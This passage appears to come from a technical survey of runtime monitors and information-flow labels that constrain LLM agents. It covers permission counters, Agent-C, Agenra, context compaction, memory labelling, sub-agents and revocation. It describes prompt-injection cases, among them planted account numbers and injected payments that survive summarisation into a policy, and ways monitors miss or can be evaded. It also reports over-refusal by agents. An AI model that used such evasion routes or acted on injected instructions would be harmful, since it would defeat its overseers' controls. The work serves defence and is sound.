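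Tracking the order of events takes little extra memory. With ten kinds of event, there are 1,024 possible sets of kinds that have occurred, which take 10 bits to store. If the monitor also sorts those kinds by when each last happened, there are 9,864,101 possible lists, which take 24 bits. Rules that depend on order are harder to write, but designers can reduce the difficulty by giving each rule its own automaton and running the automata side by side. The monitor then allows only the steps that all of them allow, so the firm could test the review rule without thinking about the wall.

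### Permissions that run out

Suppose the agent may send the report only once. A list of the kinds of event that have occurred is the same after one send as after two, so the monitor has to count. A limit of *n* uses requires a counter with *n* + 1 values. For a limit per period, the monitor must also store times. To refuse a third payment within six hours, for example, it stores the times of the last two payments.

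Counters take little space, but they make a policy hard to change safely. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for agents in which permissions have a limited number of uses. In its first example, a task may delete files A and B once each. Each deletion counts against the first permission in the policy's list that covers it and has a use left.

| Policy | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
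|---|---|---|
| 1. B, once; 2. A, once | Both succeed | Monitor refuses the second |
| 1. A or B, once; 2. A, once | Monitor refuses B | Both succeed |

The second policy only widens the first permission, yet it blocks a legitimate task. Deleting A now uses up permission 1, and permission 2 doesn't cover B. The policy also lets the agent delete A twice, which nobody intended. Testing each deletion separately would not reveal either problem, nor would deleting B before A.

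A better way of choosing permissions would fix this example but not every example. Suppose one permission allows the agent to delete file A or B, another allows it to delete A or C, and each can be used once. The agent first deletes A. If the monitor counts the deletion against the first permission, the agent can't delete B next, and if the deletion counts against the second, the agent can't delete C. The monitor has to choose before the agent makes its next request. Shivakumar and colleagues credit this result to Barth and Mitchell's work on licences for digital media. A designer can avoid the problem by giving each file its own counter, but then can't offer a shared allowance, such as five messages in total to any of ten clients.

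Agenra therefore checks each change to a policy before anyone uses it. The checker tries to prove that whenever the old permissions could cover a call, the new ones can too, however many calls came before. Some kinds of change always meet this condition, such as raising a limit or adding a permission at the end of the list. For others, the checker compares the old and new counters step by step.

Shivakumar and colleagues tested the checker on 51 policy changes, of which 21 kept every legitimate sequence of calls and 30 lost at least one. The checker approved all 21 and none of the 30. It approved 16 of the 21 by looking only at the form of the change, and the other five by comparing counters. The researchers wrote the 51 changes themselves, 24 of them by reordering a single policy with four permissions, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the checker would do on changes that companies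 make. The checker also approved the one real change they tried, in which an app builder called Dyad raised its free allowance from five messages to ten.

Approval only means that everything that used to work still works. For example, a change that lets the agent send the report twice instead of once passes the check. A firm needs a separate check for actions that should stay impossible.

A designer must also decide whether a failed attempt counts. Dyad restores the message allowance if sending fails, whereas Agenra still counts the attempt. Agenra's choice is safer for payments, because a retry could pay the supplier twice.

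### Matching values across calls

To enforce a rule about which customer, account or file a call concerns, the monitor must track more than the number of calls. The firm can list its nine clients in advance and treat "read Alder" as a separate event. But it can't list every account number that might appear in an invoice, so the monitor has to store values as they appear and compare them with later ones.

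*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules on customer-service agents. In one test, a customer asks to return a camera and gives an order number. The agent may fetch the order's details only if an earlier lookup by email found the customer who owns that order. An agent with DynaGuard, an earlier safeguard that uses a second language model to check whether each output follows the policy, opened the order immediately and revealed its details.

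Agent-C works in five steps:

1. It records every call, its result and some facts about the tools' data, such as who owns an order.
2. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the end of this record.
3. It translates the record and the rules into a logical formula.
4. A solver, a program that looks for a way to make a formula true, checks whether the record still satisfies the rules.
5. If it does, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

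On τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service, it had these effects:

| Model | Rule-following without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Tasks completed without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% is expected from a system that blocks every call its rules don't allow, and it doesn't show whether the rules are right. The gain in completed tasks is more interesting, because a monitor usually reduces the number completed. But Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so some of the gain may come from tasks that agents previously finished by breaking a rule.

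The ownership check also needs information from outside the agent's history. The agent's past calls may never have shown who owns the order, so Agent-C looks this up in the shop's database. Even a monitor that remembered every call would need such lookups for rules that depend on the current state of the world.

A less flattering test comes from Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, a program that checks temporal-logic formulas, without running any agents. Some runs came from AgentDojo, and others from STAC, a set of 483 attacks made of calls that look harmless one by one. They began with five general rules, each of which says that a risky kind of action needs an earlier approval. For deletions the rule is

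□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*)).

The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's legitimate runs, which is far too many for a monitor that blocks calls. The temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these figures. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and then leaves the agent to work, so the runs contain no approvals and the formula flags every risky kind of action. Kekatos and colleagues say a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts.

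A rule that compares values did better. It flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data the agent had retrieved. In the banking tasks, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of legitimate runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 legitimate runs, but across 700 pooled from many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms.

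The study also shows how mistakes get into the events rather than the formulas. The researchers sorted tools into types by keyword, and "ack", meant to indicate approval, matched unrelated Slack tools. The sorting also misclassified some read-only tools as approvals or payments. After the researchers fixed both errors, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. A firm with a few dozen tools should classify them by hand.

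The AgentDojo and STAC benchmarks lack much of the data a history rule needs. None of their recorded runs has real timestamps, and only three of the 483 STAC attacks contain an approval before the harmful step. In τ-bench, where agents must ask before they change anything, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain the user's permission before a change. The poor results on approvals therefore reflect the benchmarks more than the monitors. A firm can avoid the same gap by recording the time of each call and an identifier for each approval from the start.

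### Where each value came from

The monitor may recognize an account number because an attacker planted it in what the agent read. Kekatos and colleagues planted a single line with the attacker's account, formatted like an entry in the account data. The payee rule then accepted 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged, and a similar rule for email recipients accepted 99%.

The stored values are the same whether the number came from the bank's records or from the attacker, so the monitor also has to store where each value came from. Kekatos and colleagues changed the rule to trust a payee only if it appeared in the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. After this change, the planted line never worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The change wouldn't help if the attacker altered the bank's records.

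Agenra tracks the lineage of every value, meaning the call that produced it and the earlier values that call used. The agent refers to stored results by name, much as in FIDES, so the monitor can identify exactly which result the agent is trying to send. In the main test task, the agent has to remove the private fields from a report with a tool called Sanitize, look up Alice's address and send her the result once. One rule requires the email body to come from Sanitize and rejects identical text from another tool. Another requires the address to come from a particular directory lookup. If a second lookup returns a different address, the monitor accepts neither address for the rest of the task.

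It is easy to leave a rule out of a policy this detailed. The first version had no rule about where the email's body came from, so it allowed the agent to send Alice any public text. In trials, agents proposed five emails whose body came from the wrong source, and this version would have allowed them. The researchers added the missing rule, but an agent could still run Sanitize on a stranger's text and send Alice the result, so they needed a second rule about what goes into Sanitize. The language's own designers missed two conditions in a task this small, so other developers will probably miss more.

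Checking such a policy thoroughly is slow. Agenra can look for forbidden emails by trying every possible sequence of calls and reviews up to a given length. This took 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight, and an agent that works for days may make thousands of calls. Checking a change to the permissions took about a tenth of a second, because that check doesn't go through the sequences one by one.

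The benefit in practice is still unclear. When attackers tried to make agents send the raw report, an unprotected Qwen model did so in 15 of 20 runs and a Hermes model in one. With Agenra, neither model sent it, but a short guard the researchers wrote by hand worked equally well. A confidentiality label on the report is enough to stop this attack, so the trials provide little evidence about whether tracking lineage helps. In separate trials with newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard.

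Lineage also helps much less with text that the model writes, because the monitor has to record everything in the context as a source of that text, which gives it the same label as the running label. Lineage is most useful for values that the agent passes on unchanged, such as account numbers, addresses and attachments, which are often the values an attacker most wants to replace.

### What watching one run cannot guarantee

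Schneider proved that if a monitor watches a single run and can do nothing but stop it, the monitor can enforce only safety properties, however much it remembers. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, any run that breaks the property has a finite beginning that already breaks it, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "Never send before a review" and the Chinese Wall are both safety properties.

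"The agent will finish the report" is not a safety property. However long the agent has been idle, it might still finish tomorrow, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. The monitor also can't make the agent finish, because it can only refuse bad steps. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the agent doesn't prevent the deadline from passing. Schneider shows that refusing a call and letting the agent try something else, instead of ending the run, doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

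This limit affects Agent-C when a rule requires a later action, such as "after opening a file, close it". If the model tries to end the session while the file is still open, Agent-C can only end the run with an error.

A more powerful monitor can hold calls back or add calls of its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, call it an edit automaton. Suppose every payment must eventually have an entry in the firm's accounts. The agent hasn't broken this rule when it asks to pay, so a monitor that can only refuse calls would allow the payment, and the agent might never write the entry. An edit automaton holds the payment until the agent submits the entry, then releases both, so a payment without an entry never reaches the bank.

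This works for rules about complete transactions but fails when transactions overlap without end. If an agent always opens the next file before closing the current one, at least one file is always open, and the monitor can never safely release what it has held.

It also fails when the agent needs a real response. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send the email. The advisory firm could still hold Alder's report in a queue until a colleague has reviewed it, as long as the agent doesn't need Alder's answer to continue. The monitor should tell the agent that the email is waiting, because otherwise the agent may tell the client it was sent.

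No monitor of a single run can decide exactly whether a secret has influenced what the agent sends. The strict requirement, called noninterference, compares runs. For any two runs σ and σ′ that differ only in their secrets,

public outputs of σ = public outputs of σ′.

Suppose the agent reads that Alder will sign the purchase on 14 March, and then sends the airline a list of possible meeting dates that leaves out 14 March. Nothing on the list is secret, and the partner may be busy that day. To determine whether Alder's file caused the omission, the monitor would have to compare the list with what the agent would have written if the file had said something else.

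As Schneider notes, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that blocks the influence along with much else, as the running label does when it blocks every email to the airline. For ordinary software, Banerjee and Naumann instead analyse the code before it runs to show that it doesn't leak secrets under Abadi and Fournet's scheme. Nobody can yet do this dependably for a language model. A firm could run the same task many times with different secrets and compare the emails, but the model's answers also vary by chance, and a difference too rare to show up in the tests could still occur in real use.

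## Keeping the record of exposure intact over a long task

Even the running label, the simplest memory, has to stay accurate for the whole task. Over several days, an agent fills its context and replaces it with a summary, saves notes, starts sub-agents and resumes after crashes. If one of these steps keeps Alder's price but loses its label, the agent can email Birch again.

### Where the monitor can sit

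The monitor can record an exposure only if the data passes through it, so its position matters:

| Position | What it can record | What it can't record |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway, between the agent's software and its tools | Every call and result that goes through it | Text that enters the context without a tool call, such as summaries and instruction files |
| Agent runtime, the software that runs the model's loop | Everything it puts into the context | What a program does once the agent has started it |
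| Browser | Each page and embedded frame, and the site it came from | Anything the agent reads outside the browser |
| Operating system | Files and network connections that the agent's programs open on that machine | Which parts of a file reached the model, and what happens on other machines |

Muruaga puts the monitor in a gateway so that the agent has no other route to its tools. But a gateway alone misses much of the history. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) compared several kinds of log on 240 test runs, half of which contained a fault, such as a memory that had lost its source. A log of tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults, while one that also covered summaries, memory, sub-agents and rollbacks revealed 98.3%. Neither raised a false alarm. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so the gap is probably smaller for faults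 that nobody anticipated.

The advisory firm could keep the running label in the runtime, check calls at a gateway, and use an operating-system sandbox to confine any program the agent starts.

The firm must also store the record where the agent can't edit it, since an agent that could delete the record of its latest exposure would get its authority back. Muruaga's monitor blocks every call when it can't reach its log. Each log entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint, of the entry before it, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. Deleting the latest entries doesn't break it, so the monitor needs to keep a copy of the newest hash outside the log.

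### What Microsoft and Google offer

Microsoft has added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents, as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), developers set the highest confidentiality level of data each tool may send and whether the tool may run after the agent has read untrusted text. If a call breaks a rule, the framework can block it or ask a person to approve it. A trial mode tracks labels but blocks nothing.

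The announcement warns that the framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, but Microsoft's documentation gives the default for their output as "untrusted and public". The documented default protects against prompt injection but not against leaks, because an unlabelled tool that returns Alder's files would still produce "public" data. A firm with confidential files should change the default to "private". It would also need its own rules for recipients, because the framework has only three levels of confidentiality, and an email tool that may send private data could send Alder's price to Birch.

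Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on labels for GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the agent keeps one label for its context, but users have to switch the feature on and it covers only some tools. A separate open-source gateway adds labels to tools that don't supply their own and can handle lists of readers. Its example policy lets an agent post in a chat channel if the context is trusted or if every member may read the message. This is the either-or policy again, which doesn't protect against a careless agent.

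*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's Chrome limits which websites an agent can use. The design keeps two lists for each session: sites the agent may only read, and sites where it may also click and type. A separate function decides which sites are relevant to the task. This function isn't exposed to untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. The browser can also withhold an embedded advert from the model if the advert's site isn't on either list, so the model is never exposed to it. The first version of this design tracked only the sites where the agent may act.

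Chrome's lists can grow during a session and don't shrink as the agent reads, so they aren't a Chinese Wall. They limit how many sites a leak can involve, but data from any readable site can still go to any site where the agent may act. If one task involved both Alder's and Birch's customer portals, the agent could carry data from one to the other.

### When a summary replaces the context

When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the runtime usually has a model summarise the earlier part and then continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The summary must inherit the combined label of everything the summarising model read:

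*L*(summary) = *L*₁ ∧ *L*₂ ∧ … ∧ *Lₙ*.

When an agent's context is summarized, the restrictions from every document it has read should still apply, even if the summary doesn't mention a document, because that document may have influenced the rest of the summary. A monitor that stores the running label outside the context can leave it unchanged. A runtime that recalculates the label from the messages still in the context could lose those restrictions, because the original messages are gone and the summary looks like new text without a source.

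The drawback is that compaction never restores authority, and a single web page makes the whole summary untrusted. Microsoft is considering "compaction-aware label decay" to reduce this problem. That would be unsafe if it means relaxing the label merely because the original text is gone, since the summary may still contain Alder's price.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately, or replacing old tool results with placeholders. Separate summaries preserve the agent's authority only if the new context leaves out the untrusted one, because an agent that reads both gets the same label as before. The trusted part may also be small, because the agent's own messages count as untrusted once it has read a web page.

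Compaction can also remove the user's rules. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. An instruction such as "don't contact Birch" should therefore be a rule in the monitor as well as a sentence in the context.

### Keeping the user's words apart from the summary

A summary can even expand what an agent is permitted to do. Some monitors decide what to permit based on the user's latest request. Progent, for example, uses a language model to turn the request into a list of permitted calls. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,108 automatic compactions in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and in every case the software inserted the summary as a user message. A monitor that reads the latest user message would then treat the summary as the user's request.

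In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and the agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then derives a new policy from the summary, and the only payment this policy permits is the one to the attacker.

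Better summaries only partly solve the problem. Recent models flagged injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address, but they rarely flagged false information written as ordinary data. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number, the agent read a notice with a different number, and after compaction the user asked to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). With a stronger model writing the policy, the rate was 59%. Policies based on the user's messages never allowed that payment.

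Fei and colleagues prove that this weakness affects any system that has only the text to go on. Let *p*_L be the probability that the system accepts a value from a genuine record, and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Then

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which ranges from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker imitates a landlord's notices perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system accepts the fake notices at least as often as the real ones.

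Their solution gives the agent and the policy writer different texts. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy writer receives only the user's messages:

1. When a user message arrives, trusted code attaches a tag that nobody can forge without a secret key.
2. At compaction, trusted code copies the tagged messages word for word and signs the complete list in order.
3. Before the policy writer runs, a gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages.
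4. If every check passes, the gate releases the messages. Otherwise the agent gets an empty policy, which permits no calls.

As long as the keys and counters are secure, the policy writer receives all the user's messages exactly as written, or nothing. An attacker can therefore stop the agent's work but can't change the request on which the policy depends. Fei and colleagues tested the gate on 40 AgentDojo episodes that contained attacks:

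| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

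The gate's checks took less than half a millisecond per request. The agent in these episodes was the old GPT-4o-mini, but stronger models can have the problem too. In the rent test, an agent running GPT-5.4 mini paid the account in the notice in 33 of 80 episodes under the summary's policy. It attempted the payment 34 times under the gate's policy, and the monitor blocked every attempt.

The gate can't help when the user leaves the choice to a document, for example by asking the agent to pay whichever account the notice lists. It also protects only the record of what the user asked for, so the monitor still needs the running label to record what the agent has read.

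OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex on 15 October 2026. Codex's reviewer, a model that checks consequential calls, now treats summaries as the agent's words. When Fei and colleagues altered a saved summary to include a false request from the user, the old version of the reviewer approved the attacker's call in 5 of 33 cases, and the new version approved it in none. Their own version of this filter worked as well as the gate within a single running program. The filter failed when the conversation passed through a file that the agent could edit, because messages copied into the file still looked like the user's.

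### Long-term memory

Many agents also save facts for later tasks. A model reads the conversation and writes short memories, which can make a stranger's claim look like the user's own. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, using pairs of conversations that contained the same claim, such as where the user lives. In one, the user made the claim, which allowed the agent to act on it. In the other, the claim came from a source without that authority, such as a third party's report.

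Seven ways of writing memories, most adapted from existing products, were each tested with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories lost the limits on their use. The exception, a method based on the memory product Mem0 with GPT-5.5, avoided the error only because it saved none of the claims in question.

On average, the models left out 74.0% of the claims that lacked authority, saved 8.2% with their limits and saved 17.8% without them. So about two-thirds of the saved claims lost their limits. Across the 48 combinations, the share of all these claims that the models saved without limits ranged from 2.6% to 44.3%.

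Zhan and colleagues then gave models a memory and a task that depended on it:

| What came with the memory | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| A description of the source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| A correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The strictest label from the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

When the source wasn't indicated, the models acted on both kinds of memory about equally often. The last row shows the running label's rule, which blocked nearly all legitimate actions because every conversation also contained tool results. Even with a correct label, GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions, so a monitor should enforce the label instead of relying on the model to follow it.

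Labelling each memory by its own source has a much smaller downside, but it requires identifying that source. Zhan and colleagues used a model, and its labels were right for 98.7% of 4,453 memories and too permissive for 0.6%. In a test of the whole process, these labels reduced unauthorised actions from 59 of 350 to none, while completed legitimate tasks went from 139 to 140. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model assigning labels can be a target for prompt injection because it reads untrusted text. A firm could reduce this risk by saving the user's statements word for word with a link to the original message, so that ordinary code can check them. Every other memory would get the strictest label.

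Always using the strictest label is safer for confidentiality, because a secret can influence a memory without appearing in it. Retrieving a memory is also an exposure, so the monitor should filter memories by label before the agent receives them. Otherwise, a search during Birch's session might return a note about Alder.

### Files, saved sessions and caches

When an agent writes a file, the file should get the agent's running label combined with any label it already has. When the agent reads the file again, the monitor should add the file's label to the running label. The monitor must store the label outside the file and preserve it when a program copies or renames the file. Over time, shared notes become as restricted as the most restricted session that has edited them, so the firm should keep a separate notes folder for each client.

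Some files influence an agent more than ordinary notes do. Fei and colleagues describe a project instruction file that an agent can edit and that its software loads as a user message in the next session. If the agent copied a sentence from a web page into this file, the sentence would later look like an instruction from the user. The monitor should label the file by who wrote it or stop the agent from editing it.

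Microsoft advises developers to treat a session restored from an untrusted source as untrusted input, because someone could have altered the record of who wrote each message. If the saved session and the monitor's own record differ, the monitor should use the more restrictive label.

Discarding text doesn't always end its influence, as the shared-cache experiment with two clients also suggested. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of agents that abandoned part of a task and removed its text from the conversation. The server's cache still held intermediate results from that text, and these changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Restoring a copy from before the abandoned step did too, and it avoids reprocessing the whole conversation. The monitor should keep the old label until the server has done one of these.

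### Sub-agents that start with an empty context

A new sub-agent may have an empty context, but its parent usually writes its instructions. Fei and colleagues found that Claude Code delivers these instructions as a user message. A parent that has read Alder's price can mention it there, so the sub-agent should start with the parent's running label. Under this rule, an agent that has opened Alder's files can no longer delegate an unrestricted web search. The firm could avoid this if the partner wrote the search task before the session began and the sub-agent received nothing from the parent. A child branch instead limits what the sub-agent can pass back to its parent.

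Permissions should narrow in the same way. Muruaga gives each agent a set of resources *R*, action types *A*, data classes *D* and prohibited combinations *X*. A sub-agent gets its parent's permissions combined with those for its own role:

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

Suppose the parent may read and email files about Alder and the airline, and the sub-agent's role allows it to read and edit files about Alder and Birch. The sub-agent may then read files about Alder and do nothing else. It also inherits every prohibition on its parent, and whatever the parent has already used from a shared allowance counts against it. Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can reach can't grow as work passes down the chain.

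Muruaga's full list of prohibited combinations blocked every theft in InjecAgent, a benchmark with 544 data-theft cases, but removing a single pair let 39.9% through. Muruaga's monitor also checks each call against a purpose stated at the start, to catch harmful actions that don't involve a prohibited combination. In the AgentDojo tests with inserted attack calls, this check reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that changed data from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event.

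### Calls already under way

An agent can lose authority while one of its earlier calls is still waiting. Suppose it schedules an email on Monday to go out on Thursday, then opens Alder's file. If the agent fixed the text and recipient when it scheduled the email, the email can't reveal anything from the file, so the monitor can let it send. But if the scheduled job will attach the latest draft on Thursday, the email could leak the file's contents. The monitor should store a label with each waiting call and recheck anything the call fetches when it runs.

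A harder case arises when a person withdraws authority and everything that depends on it has to stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual methods aren't enough. Cancelling a task only asks a service to stop. Ending the agent's program doesn't remove messages it has already placed in a queue elsewhere, and revoking its password may not affect a job that another service has already accepted. They propose this procedure:

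1. A central ledger ends the old grant of authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Every service that can carry out a consequential action sets up a fence, a check just before the action that refuses anything relying on the old grant.
3. Each service accounts for what it accepted before its fence went up and for any work it passed to another service.
4. The controller confirms that the grant can have no further effect only if all these accounts match. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", however long the controller has waited.

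In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action still went ahead in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that ended the grant without fences. Fences blocked it in both runs that used them. All 17 test cases had the expected outcome, but none involved a real outside service. If an email provider offers no fence, expiry time or reliable status report, the firm can't confirm that a waiting email has been stopped. The procedure can't recall an email that has already been sent.

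Some sub-agents work under two grants, such as one for Alder and one for the airline. If Alder's grant ends, Zhu and Wang let the sub-agent continue once it has explicitly switched to the airline's. The switch changes which authority the sub-agent uses but not what it has already read, so it must keep Alder's label.

### Sub-agents that run at the same time

Parallel sub-agents can break a rule together even if each request passes the monitor's check. Suppose a session may not both read a confidential file and email an outsider. One sub-agent asks to read Alder's file just as another asks to email an outsider. If the monitor checks both requests before it records either, it finds no conflict and allows both. The same mistake could let two sub-agents each get permission to pay £6,000 when only £10,000 is left in the budget.

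Muruaga's proof that the monitor prevents prohibited combinations assumes that the monitor handles requests one at a time, checking each one and recording its decision as a single step before considering the next. The permitted calls can then run in parallel. The median time for a full check was about 0.05 milliseconds on an idle laptop, so a hundred requests would take roughly 5 milliseconds. This measurement excluded network delays, which would add more time if agents on several machines shared one monitor.

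Handling requests in order doesn't help if the monitor keeps a separate history for each session. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker read data in one session and sent it in another, and the monitor allowed both steps because it tracked combinations only within a session. Labels on files and memories can prevent this when the data passes through them. If the first session saves Alder's price in a note, the second session inherits Alder's restrictions when it opens the note, and the monitor blocks the email to Birch.

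## Planning a task so that authority lasts

With an accurate record, the monitor can determine what an agent may still do, but how quickly the agent loses authority depends largely on its plan. Two agents with the same task, files and rules can end the week with different permissions because one opened a file on Monday and the other waited until Friday.

### When a harmless read blocks the goal

The agent needs the firm's memo on fees to prepare the invoice, but once it reads the memo, it can no longer email Alder. If it reads the memo before sending the report, it can't finish the job, even though the monitor allowed every step up to that point.

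*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses the term "exposure planning" for choosing when to read and when to act. Its monitor tracks everyone whose text has influenced the agent and allows an action only if all of them may perform it. Suppose Ann may update the price list and Ben may update the staff list. A task requires both updates, each based on a document by the person responsible for that list. An agent that reads both documents first can't make either update, because Ben may not change the price list and Ann may not change the staff list.

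Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose reading Ann's document, making Ann's update, and then doing the same for Ben. Under their own rule this order isn't enough, because Ann's document is still in the context when the agent tries to change the staff list. Ben's half has to run in a separate branch that has never seen Ann's document. If a single update needs both documents, neither reordering nor splitting the task will work. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have not tested exposure planning with a language model as the planner.

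A planner should also check history conditions, starting with those that forbid an earlier event. If an action requires that no payment has been made, an agent that has already paid can no longer meet the condition, because the record of past events only grows. In Kravchenko and colleagues' system, only a ruling under a waiver registered in advance can clear such a block. Conditions that require an earlier event are easier to recover from. For example, if an email requires an earlier review, an agent that forgot the review can still get one before sending.

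### The habit of gathering everything first

People often do all their research before they act, and many agents do the same. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) tested 11 model configurations on 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request, but the company's records permit it in only one. For example, an agent paying a new recipient should check that the recipient has passed verification before it opens their confidential bank details.

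In the tasks where the request was not permitted, agents committed 1,115 violations. Of these, 78.3% were premature reads of protected information, and about four in five of those reads happened at the agent's first step. Only 9.3% of the violations were wrong decisions by agents that had already found the relevant facts. The 78.3% figure depends on the choice of tasks, because 42 of the 100 restrict what the agent may read, and the researchers chose tasks partly by how models performed on them.

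Testing only final actions would miss most of these early reads. On the tasks with restricted reading, Gemini 4 Neon read too early in 81.7% of the cases where it should have waited, but it never went on to take a prohibited action. GPT 6.2 Astra read too early in only 13.5% of those cases, but across all the tasks it refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests, so caution alone isn't a good substitute for a plan.

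Zhao and Lin then gave four models a short checklist for each task, which named the policy and the conditions to confirm but didn't reveal whether the conditions were met. On 12 tasks with restricted reading, the models' success rates rose from 30.6–86.1% to 97.2–100%. The models could apply the rules, but without the checklist they often failed to anticipate them. Because the models were given the checklists, the experiment doesn't show that agents can work out the requirements themselves.

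### A procedure for ordering the steps

A planner, which may be a person, ordinary code or the agent itself, can order a task like this:

1. For each step, list what it reads, what its action requires and which earlier outputs it needs.
2. Draw an arrow from step X to step Y if Y needs X's output.
3. Also draw an arrow from X to Y if the monitor would refuse X's action after the agent had read what Y reads.
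4. If the arrows form no loop, do the steps in any order that follows them.
5. If they form a loop, some action depends on a read that forbids it. Split the task or schedule an approval.

For rules based on the running label, it is enough to check the steps in pairs. If *Q* is the set of people who will receive an email, and the agent has read two files with reader sets *R*₁ and *R*₂, then

*Q* ⊆ *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ exactly when *Q* ⊆ *R*₁ and *Q* ⊆ *R*₂.

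Under some permission rules, two files together block an email only if at least one of them would block it alone. The planner can then check a task by looking at pairs of steps. A task with 50 steps has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, which ordinary code can check almost instantly. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent that has read either private data or untrusted text can still send messages, but an agent that has read both cannot. For rules like this, the planner has to check whole sequences.

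The procedure below covers five steps of the advisory agent's job. The partner's request contains nothing confidential. The agent may save drafts and unapproved invoices after reading untrusted text, because neither takes effect until a person acts on it. The partner can approve an email the agent writes after reading untrusted text, but can't let more people read a file.

| Step | What it reads | What its action requires | Outputs it needs |
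|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm: email Alder the time of Thursday's call | Nothing new | Trusted context; Alder among the readers | None |
| Search: look for market news on the web | Web pages, which are public and untrusted | Nothing confidential in the context, because the query leaves the firm | None |
| Draft: write the report | Alder's files, for the partner, analyst and Alder | No competitor's data in the context | Market news |
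| Send: email the report to Alder | Nothing new | Trusted context; Alder among the readers | The draft |
| Invoice: prepare the invoice | The memo on fees, for the partner and analyst | Partner and analyst among the readers | None |

The agent must confirm the call before it searches, because reading web pages will make its context untrusted. It must search before it drafts, because the draft needs the news and reading Alder's files would block the search. It must send the report before it prepares the invoice, because reading the memo would remove Alder from the permitted readers.

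There is one loop. The report needs the market news, but reading the news makes the context untrusted, which blocks the email. No order can avoid this, so the plan includes the partner's approval of the report just before the agent sends it. Swapping the last two steps ruins the plan:

| Order that completes | Running label afterwards | Order that gets stuck | Running label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
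| Confirm | All five readers; trusted | Confirm | All five readers; trusted |
| Search | All five readers; untrusted | Search | All five readers; untrusted |
| Draft | Partner, analyst, Alder; untrusted | Draft | Partner, analyst, Alder; untrusted |
| Send, with approval | No change | Invoice | Partner, analyst; untrusted |
| Invoice | Partner, analyst; untrusted | Send | Refused, even with approval |

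If the planner checked only which outputs each step needs, it would accept 5!/3! = 20 orders. Only one can be completed with a single approval. Three more need two approvals, because the agent confirms the call after reading the web. The other 16 cannot be completed.

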